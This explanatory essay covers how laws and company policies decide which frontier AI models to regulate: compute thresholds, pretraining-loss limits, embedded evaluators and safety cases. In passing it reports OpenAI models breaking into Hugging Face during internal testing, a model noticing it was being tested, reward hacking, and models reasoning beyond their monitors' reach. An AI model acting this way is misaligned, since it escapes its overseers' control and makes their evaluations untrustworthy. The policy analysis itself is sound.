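The evidence from these pilots is encouraging but limited. In three weeks, one outsider found flaws that employees had missed, but that doesn't show that a permanent team would keep finding them or that a company would fix them. At OpenAI, the evaluators could not question the model involved or directly examine data from the affected systems. They also had so much material that they had to leave substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

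For the acceleration study, Anthropic gave METR figures on each stage of training, test scores for internal models, interviews with staff and forecasts of a future model's results. The forecasts may be the most useful for deciding when to test again, because outsiders usually have to extrapolate from public models, while a developer has early measurements of the next one.

Embedded evaluators would not replace every other kind of assessment. Charnock and colleagues recommend that these evaluators start with the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and the models' alignment. Someone would still have to test whether a new model helps novices make a virus, and evaluators inside the company would not be able to run a laboratory trial much faster.

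### Objections to embedding

The most immediate problem with continuous assessment is staffing. Covering several developers would require many more people than the handful who ran the pilots, and they would need to understand AI research as well as security. The work also takes up the developer's staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a dedicated contact at each company, which would reduce administration but not the hours evaluators spend on the assessment itself. Where continuous assessment isn't yet feasible, they would accept periodic visits with follow-ups after important events, but only as a temporary substitute.

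An evaluator's independence is harder to protect when it works closely with the company. An evaluator who needs the company's cooperation every day has a reason not to offend it, and may gradually adopt its assumptions. For its external reviews, Anthropic excludes organisations with a financial interest in the company and people with close personal ties to anyone there. It also wants reviewers whose income and reputation don't depend entirely on working with AI companies. But Anthropic selects the reviewers, after consulting its board and with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company.

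METR's two reviews of the August report show the problem with redaction. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or cut any part of it, but cut nothing. For the acceleration study, METR saw much more, but Anthropic cut most of the key evidence.

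So better access may leave the public less able to check the findings. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk METR was studying. But readers have to trust METR's judgement of the missing evidence, and METR said much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

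The terms of the acceleration study gave readers some protection. METR could reveal that Anthropic had made cuts and how far METR's conclusions depended on the cut material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Charnock and colleagues recommend a similar rule, under which the developer could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluator would keep control of the text. When Stelling and colleagues rated twelve companies' policies in 2025, all scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports.

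All of this still depends on the companies' consent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company is "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has made a similar promise. Either company could narrow or end the access, and would have most reason to do so when the findings were worst. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board, and eventually to a government body if everything else fails.

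The law doesn't yet ensure that assessments are repeated as models change. Illinois will require large developers to commission an independent audit every year, but the audit checks whether a company has complied with the law, not whether its newest model is safe. At its recent pace, Anthropic would release about five versions of Opus between audits.

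## How can a law decide which developers and models it covers?

Illinois's annual audits will apply only to large developers of the most advanced models, so the state needs a way to identify them. Every law on dangerous AI needs a similar test to decide whom and what it covers. A dangerous-capability assessment can't be the first test, because developers have to act before there is a finished model to assess. For example, they have to protect the weights from theft during training and budget for any safeguards the law requires. A regulator also needs a way to find the models worth assessing.

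Lawmakers have mostly chosen among the first four quantities in this table. In November 2026, OpenAI suggested the last one as a limit on development.

| Test | When the answer is known | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | The same ability needs less compute each year |
| Company size | Every year, whatever the company trains | Small developers can build or modify dangerous models |
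| Measured capability | After training and weeks of testing | The result depends on elicitation |
| Designation by a regulator | After the regulator has investigated | It is slow, and companies can challenge it |
| Pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts text before later training) | At the end of pretraining, though developers can forecast it | It misses gains from later training |

Most laws combine several tests, because the test that measures danger most directly gives a result last, and the tests that give earlier results are weak indicators of danger.

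### The EU's presumption

The EU AI Act of 2024 reserves its strictest rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, including pretraining, fine-tuning and generating artificial training data.

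The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must supply evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It considers test results, the size of the model and its training data, and how many people use it, among other things.

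The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and can extend this by another three. Even without an extension, METR's time horizon could double in that time.

### The American state laws

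California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) or other material modification by the developer. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, such a model. It becomes a *large* frontier developer, with extra duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

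New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute threshold and revenue figure. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 had measured size by spending on computing, with a threshold of $100 million. It also covered models made by distillation (training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one) if the computing cost more than $5 million. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, resembles the other two laws and likewise directs its audits at large frontier developers.

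Under California's law, a company must have started a training run above 10^26 operations to count as a frontier developer, whatever its revenue. A company with $50 billion in revenue that has never started such a run isn't covered. If dangerous models can eventually be trained with less compute, the revenue test won't bring in developers that have never crossed the threshold.

Under California's SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The department can only recommend changes, and a bill passed in 2027 to make them would normally take effect in January 2028, two years after SB 53 did.

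### How a compute line ages

Suppose an ability takes C₀ FLOP to train today, and better methods divide that figure by g every year. The compute needed falls below a line L after t years:

t = ln(C₀ / L) / ln g

Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies Epoch's capability index, put g at about 6 in December 2025. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP would take about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and less than 10^25 after about 15 months.

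Estimates of g vary widely. Rahman, Guo and colleagues analysed more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on LessWrong, looks at how little compute later models need to match earlier ones. Its discussion also covers estimates of 16-fold to 26-fold a year, and one participant thought the method overstated progress.

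| Estimate | Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Time from 10^26 to below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 2.8 | 27 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 15 months |
| LessWrong discussion, lower figure | 16 | 10 months |
| LessWrong post | 60 | 7 months |

Even on the slowest of these estimates, a model with capabilities that a California regulator would want the law to cover in 2026 could fall below the law's threshold by 2028 or 2029. But Rahman and colleagues' interval is so wide that this might take anywhere from seven months to six years. That evidence is too uncertain to justify writing a schedule of falling thresholds into a statute, which is a reason to let an agency adjust the threshold.

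Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall depends on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to keep covering an ability that initially took 10^26 FLOP to reach, and the compute needed falls at Ho and colleagues' rate, the threshold would have to drop to 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP after two years and 4.6 × 10^23 after three. It would then also cover many inefficiently trained models that lack the ability. If the law is meant to cover only the most advanced models, the threshold should follow the size of the leading developers' training runs, rising if those runs grow.

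The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparing a model with the most advanced ones, which suggests the second aim. This is the wrong comparison for some dangers, because a model that can help a novice make a virus is just as dangerous when many other models are more capable.

### What Kaplan disclosed about Claude

Until late 2026, outsiders could only guess how outdated the compute threshold had become. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many had used considerably less.

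backslashN (2026) says in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread about the disclosure, that the figure covers the later stages of training as well as pretraining. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" allows for some larger models. He thinks Mythos and Fable could have used more than 10^26 operations, and that Opus 5.5 probably did. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under California's law, because one such model is enough. But many of its models would not count as frontier models, although they are among the most capable in the world.

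Kaplan expects the problem to get worse. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the disclosure, reports his view that a developer could stay at the frontier without a single training run above 10^26 FLOP. It also reports that Anthropic has urged lawmakers since June to lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP. At a sixfold yearly gain, about 15 months of progress would offset that tenfold reduction.

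### The defence of compute

A developer can calculate compute in advance, which is its main advantage as a threshold. For a standard language model, pretraining takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^25 operations. The developer would know before starting that this was just under California's threshold, and that a modest amount of reinforcement learning afterwards would push the total above it.

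A large training run is also hard to hide. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations occupies about 29,000 chips for 100 days. Such a run produces invoices, electricity bills and data-centre records. A test score gives much less evidence of how hard the tester tried.

Developers can still dispute which computation should count. In distillation, a small model learns from a large one's answers, so it benefits from computation that its own training run doesn't include. The EU counts the computation spent on generating the training data, and the 2025 version of New York's bill dealt with distillation directly. Neither approach covers the extra computation people use when they run a model, even though that computation can also make the model much better at hacking.

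A threshold used as a first filter doesn't have to be accurate. If a harmless model crosses it by mistake, the developer only has to do some paperwork, as long as it can then show that the model is harmless. A dangerous model below the threshold is a bigger problem, because no later step will catch it unless the law has another way to cover it. In the EU, the Commission can designate such models, but California's definitions have no equivalent.

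Lower training costs also make enforcement harder. backslashN points out that many proposals for international agreements rely on monitoring the largest computing clusters, and worries that unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough to train dangerous models. Kaplan's figures make that worry reasonable, though they come from a company with unusually good methods that others would first have to learn or copy.

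### Testing or designating models instead

A law could define coverage by what a model can do. The EU AI Act formally does this, using training compute only as grounds for presuming capability. This approach avoids the ageing problem because a dangerous ability stays dangerous however little it costs to produce. But a developer learns whether its model is covered only after training it. If a statute named a particular test, the test's faults would affect who is covered. A correction like the one METR made to its time horizons in March 2026 could then change a company's legal duties. A developer could also put less effort into testing to avoid being covered.

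Designation replaces the fixed test with a regulator's judgement. The regulator can consider a new kind of evidence as soon as it appears, but it first has to learn that a model exists, then justify its decision and perhaps defend it in court. A court challenge can take more than a year. In December 2014, US financial regulators designated the insurer MetLife as important enough to the financial system to need extra supervision. MetLife sued, and a court cancelled the designation in March 2016. An AI developer would probably replace its model several times during a dispute that long.

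### Regulating the company

A law can instead regulate the company and apply the rules to whatever it builds. A rule that applies to Anthropic doesn't expire when the company replaces a model. Many of the risks also apply to the company as a whole. Security against theft covers every model on its servers, and the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during internal testing, when there was no release to regulate. Developers would also have less reason to keep each training run just below a threshold.

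Revenue is easy to verify from audited accounts, but it is a poor measure of a company's research. A new company can raise billions of dollars and train a leading model before it sells anything. California also uses the previous calendar year's figure, so a company that passes $500 million in early 2027 doesn't count as a large developer until 2028.

A law could cover developers based on how much they spend on computing, as New York's 2025 bill does. This would include a well-funded start-up, and it may stay useful for longer than a limit on single training runs. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, generating synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company could train every model with less than 10^26 FLOP and still use far more than that in total over a year.

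A test based on company size works badly once a capability spreads. If training efficiency improves sixfold each year and chip prices don't change, matching the result of a $100 million training run would cost about $17 million after one year and less than $3 million after two. Companies far below any plausible size limit can afford that. The best open-weight models already trail closed ones by well under a year on most estimates, and anyone who downloads one can modify it for even less.

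Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model takes on the original developer's role if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Yet Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as training the model. Nearly everyone who makes an open-weight model more dangerous would therefore stay below the threshold, including an attacker who retrains it to stop refusing harmful requests.

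Company-based rules are best at controlling the first appearance of a dangerous ability, which usually happens at a large developer, and much weaker at controlling its spread. A legislature could add a rule for anyone who releases the weights of a sufficiently capable model, whatever the developer's size, but it would again need a way to decide which models are capable enough.

### OpenAI's proposed limit

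Late in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public about a measure that might keep its meaning across model generations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed on November 22 that developers compare their models by pretraining loss. During pretraining, a model learns to predict each token of a text from the ones before it. Its loss is the average of its surprise at the correct tokens:

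L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(correct token)

Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss. If a model always gave the correct token a 25% probability, its loss would be 1.39 and its perplexity 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Pachocki's figures are log-perplexities, which are the same as losses.

Loss has several of the properties a law needs. It sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't saturate as quickly as ordinary tests, and can be measured before reinforcement learning, the stage at which some dangerous behaviour may appear. Unlike compute, it also reflects better methods, so a developer that uses them to reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute gets the same score.

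Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross these limits until they had met a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting transformative new abilities at log-perplexities of about 0.68 to 0.70. 机器之心 reports log-perplexities of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model.

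How soon OpenAI would reach that range depends on which trend continues. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed, for METR, the results OpenAI had published for 13 models on text from its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Starting from 0.732, the loss would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four at the faster rate, compared with about 17 and 28 months at the slower rate.

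The faster trend may not last. gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once, so the steep fall could be a one-off catch-up. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but thinks METR should have considered it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. The post expresses doubt about this, but notes that OpenAI admits it used little text.

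Anthropic's own figures give gw some support. 机器之心 reports that loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and then to 0.225 for an internal model in November 2026. Loss fell about 1.7 times as fast in the second period, a far smaller acceleration than OpenAI's. The comparison is rough because it splits the series a year earlier than METR did and ends with an unreleased model.

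### One limit for two companies

The two companies' losses can't be compared directly, because each measures its own models on its own text and they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a passage, with a total surprise of 1,000. If one company splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 2,000, their losses are 0.77 and 0.50. If the lowest loss allowed were 0.70, the second company would have to stop and the first could carry on.

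Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens fixes this problem, and OpenAI staff replied to Davidmanheim that such an adjustment would not be hard. Developers would still need to use the same text, and it would have to be text that none of them had trained on. An independent body could keep a secret collection of text and measure every model's loss on it. But it would have to write new text regularly and link the losses on the old and new collections, just as scores on different tests have to be linked.

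### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it as a limit. The main objection is that it misses everything a model learns after pretraining. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and 机器之心 both report the comparison behind it, which uses Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
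|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The OpenAI and Anthropic losses are on different scales, so they can only be compared within each company. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Don't Worry About the Vase makes the same point with GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart with little difference in loss. A limit just beyond GPT-4 might have allowed nearly all the progress between them.

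机器之心 reports METR's finding that progress on the capability index did not accelerate nearly as much in 2026 as the improvement in OpenAI's loss. A legislator therefore couldn't assume that a given loss will correspond to the same level of ability in the next generation of models.

According to Faisal, Kaplan argues that a model's loss shows roughly the least it can do, but not how much more it might be able to do. A very low loss is therefore a good reason for a law to cover a model before anyone has tested it, but a high loss is a weaker reason to exempt one, because it doesn't show what reinforcement learning will add.

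### Making the number look worse

Kaplan also objects on technical grounds that a developer can easily raise its model's loss without making the final model worse. It could change how training slows down at the end, add other training goals, or put the test text in an unfamiliar format. Developers might do this without setting out to cheat. Customers don't pay for a low loss, and once a high loss brings a legal advantage, engineers have a reason to prefer methods that produce one.

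Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thinks developers could easily raise perplexity while barely reducing a model's useful ability. But Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is harder to distort than most plausible alternatives, except by deliberate sabotage. An outside inspector could probably catch sabotage by examining the training run, but would find it much harder to object to a legitimate method that happens to raise the loss.

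### Moving the risk to later training

Kaplan also warns that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models trained with much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks, and a badly designed reward in even one task can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave.

To support this, Kaplan published results from an automated audit of four models that went through later training together. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour:

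- Claude Haiku 5.5: 3.19
- Claude Sonnet 5.5: 3.10
- Claude Opus 5.5: 2.79
- Claude Fable 5.2: 2.67

The models with stronger pretraining behaved better, but Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most signs of detecting it was being tested, which may have improved its score. The four models differ in pretraining, not in the amount of reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't directly test what Kaplan fears.

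OpenAI found that as models' loss falls, they can do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but replies that the models used as monitors will also improve. Neither OpenAI nor Kaplan's company has shown which effect is larger.

These objections apply most strongly to a limit based on loss alone, which Pachocki didn't propose. The "other measurements" could include tests run after reinforcement learning. But OpenAI hasn't specified them, and a developer can't plan around a limit whose most important part is undefined.

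### Anthropic's alternative

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: a capability index measured after all training is done, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded evaluators would check the figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists related figures a company could publish, including how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

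Several of these criteria describe a company, so they would suit a law that covers companies. They would also cover internal models, which matters because both developers had unreleased models in November 2026 that were well ahead of their public ones. On Anthropic's index, the company's best internal model scored 186.3 and Fable 5.2 scored 179.4.

A new developer can't use any of these measures to determine in advance whether the law applies to it. Kaplan argues that a capability index is harder to manipulate than loss, since a developer would have to make its product worse or lie to lower its score. But the developer could also report a score obtained with an ordinary scaffold and a small token budget, and keep its better scaffolds for its own staff. The product would be no worse and every published number would be true, so only someone with access to the company's internal tools would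 notice.

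## What can rules require whatever a model can do?

Some duties that a law can impose begin only when someone finds that a model has a dangerous capability, so a mistaken or outdated assessment can keep them from taking effect. Others apply to every model, or to people outside the AI industry. The first three examples in this table come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The fourth comes from a 2024 White House framework on synthetic DNA.

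| Kind of rule | Example | What someone must find out about the model |
|---|---|---|
| If-then rule | OpenAI: if a model reaches a Critical threshold, "halt further development" until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Whether it has reached the threshold |
| Reasoned case for safety | Anthropic: a developer "should make a strong argument" that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | How dangerous it is with its safeguards in place |
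| Process duty | Anthropic: staff can report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish | Nothing |
| Defence outside the model | White House: researchers with federal funding should buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders | Nothing, though screeners need to know what attackers can do |

### Thresholds that outlive their tests

An if-then rule goes out of date quickly if it names a test. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, listed placeholder tasks for judging whether a model could work autonomously. Within about a year, Anthropic had switched to tasks it considered better, and it conceded that on one reading it should have amended the policy first. The policy also required a tested model to fall short of a threshold by a margin equivalent to a sixfold scale-up. Anthropic found that its methods could not confidently establish a margin of any particular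 size, and it dropped the number after 13 months.

A model crosses CB-2, Anthropic's current threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, if a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would "otherwise" require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The threshold does not specify a test. Anthropic defines the loose terms in footnotes. The team might have millions of dollars and help from people with recent doctorates, and "a small number" might mean hundreds. "Otherwise" refers to a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

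The threshold describes what people could accomplish, so it stays connected to the harm whichever model they use. Assessors can replace a saturated test without rewriting the policy, and the fixed date stops the standard from rising with each release. OpenAI also keeps test scores out of its threshold. It sets "indicative" scores on automated tests in advance, but an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews all the evidence before deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold.

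Thresholds written this way can be vague. OpenAI's High threshold for biology refers to meaningful help for novices beyond what the tools of 2021 provided. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, objects that "meaningful help" could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them.

Stating success rates in a rule would help, but the drafter would have to choose whether to compare them by ratio or by difference. If a model raises novices' chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, it makes success ten times as likely and adds 9 successes per 1,000 attempts. If it raises experts' chance from 30% to 40%, it makes success only a third more likely but adds 100 successes per 1,000 attempts. A rule meant to limit harm should use the difference, multiplied by the number of people likely to try. The ratio is more useful as an early warning. Laboratory trials measure both so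 imprecisely that assessors would still need to use judgement in cases near the threshold.

### Fixed baselines and marginal risk

A developer can also compare its model with the models its rivals already offer. The marginal risk is what the new model adds to the risk that those other models create. Suppose a rule allowed any release that raised the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by no more than 10% over its current level. After n releases that each used the full allowance, the chance would be:

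R = R₀ × 1.1ⁿ

At their recent pace, OpenAI and Anthropic together release about 12 main versions a year. The chance of an attack could therefore slightly more than triple in a year without either company breaking the rule. If both had to measure increases from the level at the start of the year, the second increase of the maximum allowed size would break it.

OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. It must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk. These conditions limit each step, but if OpenAI measured the increase from the level of risk after its rival's release, several companies could each relax a little in turn, and the small increases could add up.

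Anthropic must disclose significant absolute risk even when its own models add little to it. If marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Absolute risk could still rise, but readers would know how high the company thought it was.

Fixed baselines become harder to use as they age, because fewer people work without AI and developers withdraw old models. Testers need to record what people can do with the baseline tools while those tools are still available, and keep the tasks and results for later comparisons.

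### One threshold that lasted and one that didn't

OpenAI wrote its Critical threshold for cybersecurity in April 2025. A model can cross it by developing working attacks on unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". OpenAI applied almost identical wording to GPT-6 Astra more than 16 months later, as its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes.

Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra found and used two unknown flaws during that test. In separate exercises led by experts, it found more unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and combined them into complete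 attacks.

The test had saturated, but the threshold still made sense because a working attack on an unknown flaw is direct evidence of the ability the threshold describes. Applying it still required judgement. The examples OpenAI published involve browser software and one operating system, so outsiders have to trust that its full evidence covers "many" critical systems.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has needed much more revision:

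| Date | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Significantly advancing AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: fully automating an entry-level researcher's work, and dramatically speeding up effective scaling |
| February 2026 | Fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | Doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, as distinct from doubling researchers' productivity |
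| July 2026 | As in April, but only if progress overall speeds up, even if it would have been much slower without AI |

The February wording also described a result and fixed a baseline. But whether AI caused an acceleration depends on how fast research would have gone without it, which nobody can observe. In July, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to leave the overall rate unchanged. It also acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". By contrast, a single demonstration can show that a model has crossed OpenAI's threshold.

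The second half of OpenAI's rule held up less well than the first. In 2025 the company had not specified safeguards for Critical models but expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra and was pausing work that did not meet its new security controls. Eleven days later, the company was still planning an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

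After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until August 28. On September 1, it announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Because it announced both findings together, OpenAI never had to begin the halt that its framework literally required. It had settled the conditions for going ahead while already under pressure to release the model.

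### Anthropic's turn to argued cases

Anthropic never got such a clear demonstration in biology. In February 2026, it reported that preset capability levels had been "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models had approached some thresholds without definitely crossing them, which left the company in what it called a "zone of ambiguity".

The if-then rule still worked inside Anthropic, which added the stricter safeguards as a precaution and credits the policy with pushing it to develop better filters for dangerous requests. But Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Being unable to rule out that a model had reached the threshold was enough to justify Anthropic's own precautions, but it was a weak argument for asking everyone else to accept the same burdens.

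The new policy centers on arguments that a developer should be able to make, such as that its AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects the first versions of this argument to rest mainly on what models can't do. As models improve, the developer would need other evidence, such as monitoring, limits on what models can access, and signs that they are not inclined to deceive. Once AI systems do much of the safety research, the developer must also consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

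The duty can therefore stay the same while the evidence changes, which is the main advantage of a safety case over a list of tests or controls. But people disagree about what makes an argument strong. Anthropic acknowledges this and thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. Until then, a developer can accept its own weak argument.

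### Did Anthropic loosen its commitment?

Anthropic lists these arguments as recommendations for the whole industry and does not promise to follow them on its own. Its earlier promise was stricter. Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Sarah Myers West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, explains the old policy in the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* as a promise to stop building tools the company could not control.

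Chris Painter, who directs METR, liked the new emphasis on transparent reporting but warned of "frog-boiling", in which a company without a firm line can find a reason for each small step into danger, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. Williams and Freund add that a pause would have been a credible warning to the world, while a report that admits to unacceptable risk but defends the release would not have the same effect. They also worry that other developers will copy the weaker promise without copying the new reports.

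Anthropic's main reply is that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training models. Anthropic also says that it could not meet some of the higher standards alone, citing a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

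The new policy still makes some conditional promises. If Anthropic has a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay further work until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If all competitors with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

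The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 version had an exception for an "extreme emergency". The second version widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They had already doubted that the company would pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep.

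The critics are right that Anthropic loosened its commitment, even allowing for the exceptions. The ambiguity of its tests doesn't justify that by itself, because a company can replace preset levels with argued cases and still promise to stop if it can't make the case. Only the argument about competitors supports dropping the promise, and it is much weaker when applied to a law, because a law can bind the competitors too.

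### Duties of process

Existing laws rely mostly on duties that don't depend on what a model can do. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version with their reasons. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. It gives developers a deadline for reporting incidents, as do New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code of Practice:

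| Rule | Time allowed to report a serious incident |
|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| New York | 72 hours |
| EU Code | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

These deadlines will still apply after a test has saturated. California's definition of catastrophic risk should also last, because it refers to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is much higher, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

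A deadline can still become too slow for its purpose. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring system detects worrying activity by a model. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't clear it within another 30 minutes. A regulator who hears about an incident 15 days later can learn from it, but will usually be too late to limit the damage.

Process duties may also be too weak for a very capable model. A company can publish a poor framework and follow it exactly. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the reviewers check whether it followed its procedures and don't judge the results. Companies may keep their stricter promises out of the documents that the law enforces. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements" in California and the EU, and only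 partly overlaps with the company's Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document.

Strengthening the duties for everyone would be expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. That may be reasonable for a model that can break into hardened systems but would be wasteful for a small translation model. OpenAI therefore requires the monitoring when it trains or tests a model with tools and the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Even this standing duty depends on judging a model's capability, though comparing a new model with a named older one is easier than proving that the new model is safe.

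Rules that apply whatever a model can do last longer, but partly because they leave the hardest decision to someone else. They may be most useful for helping that person notice a problem. For example, Anthropic must share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and may not use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns. If the company underestimated a model, many people would be able to object.

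### Defences outside the model

Screening DNA orders protects against misuse whichever model an attacker uses. Companies that make synthetic DNA compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who is buying. The White House's 2024 framework used federal research money to encourage this, and scheduled a stricter standard for October 2026, when companies would begin checking sequences as short as 50 genetic letters instead of 200. In May 2025, after a change of government, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

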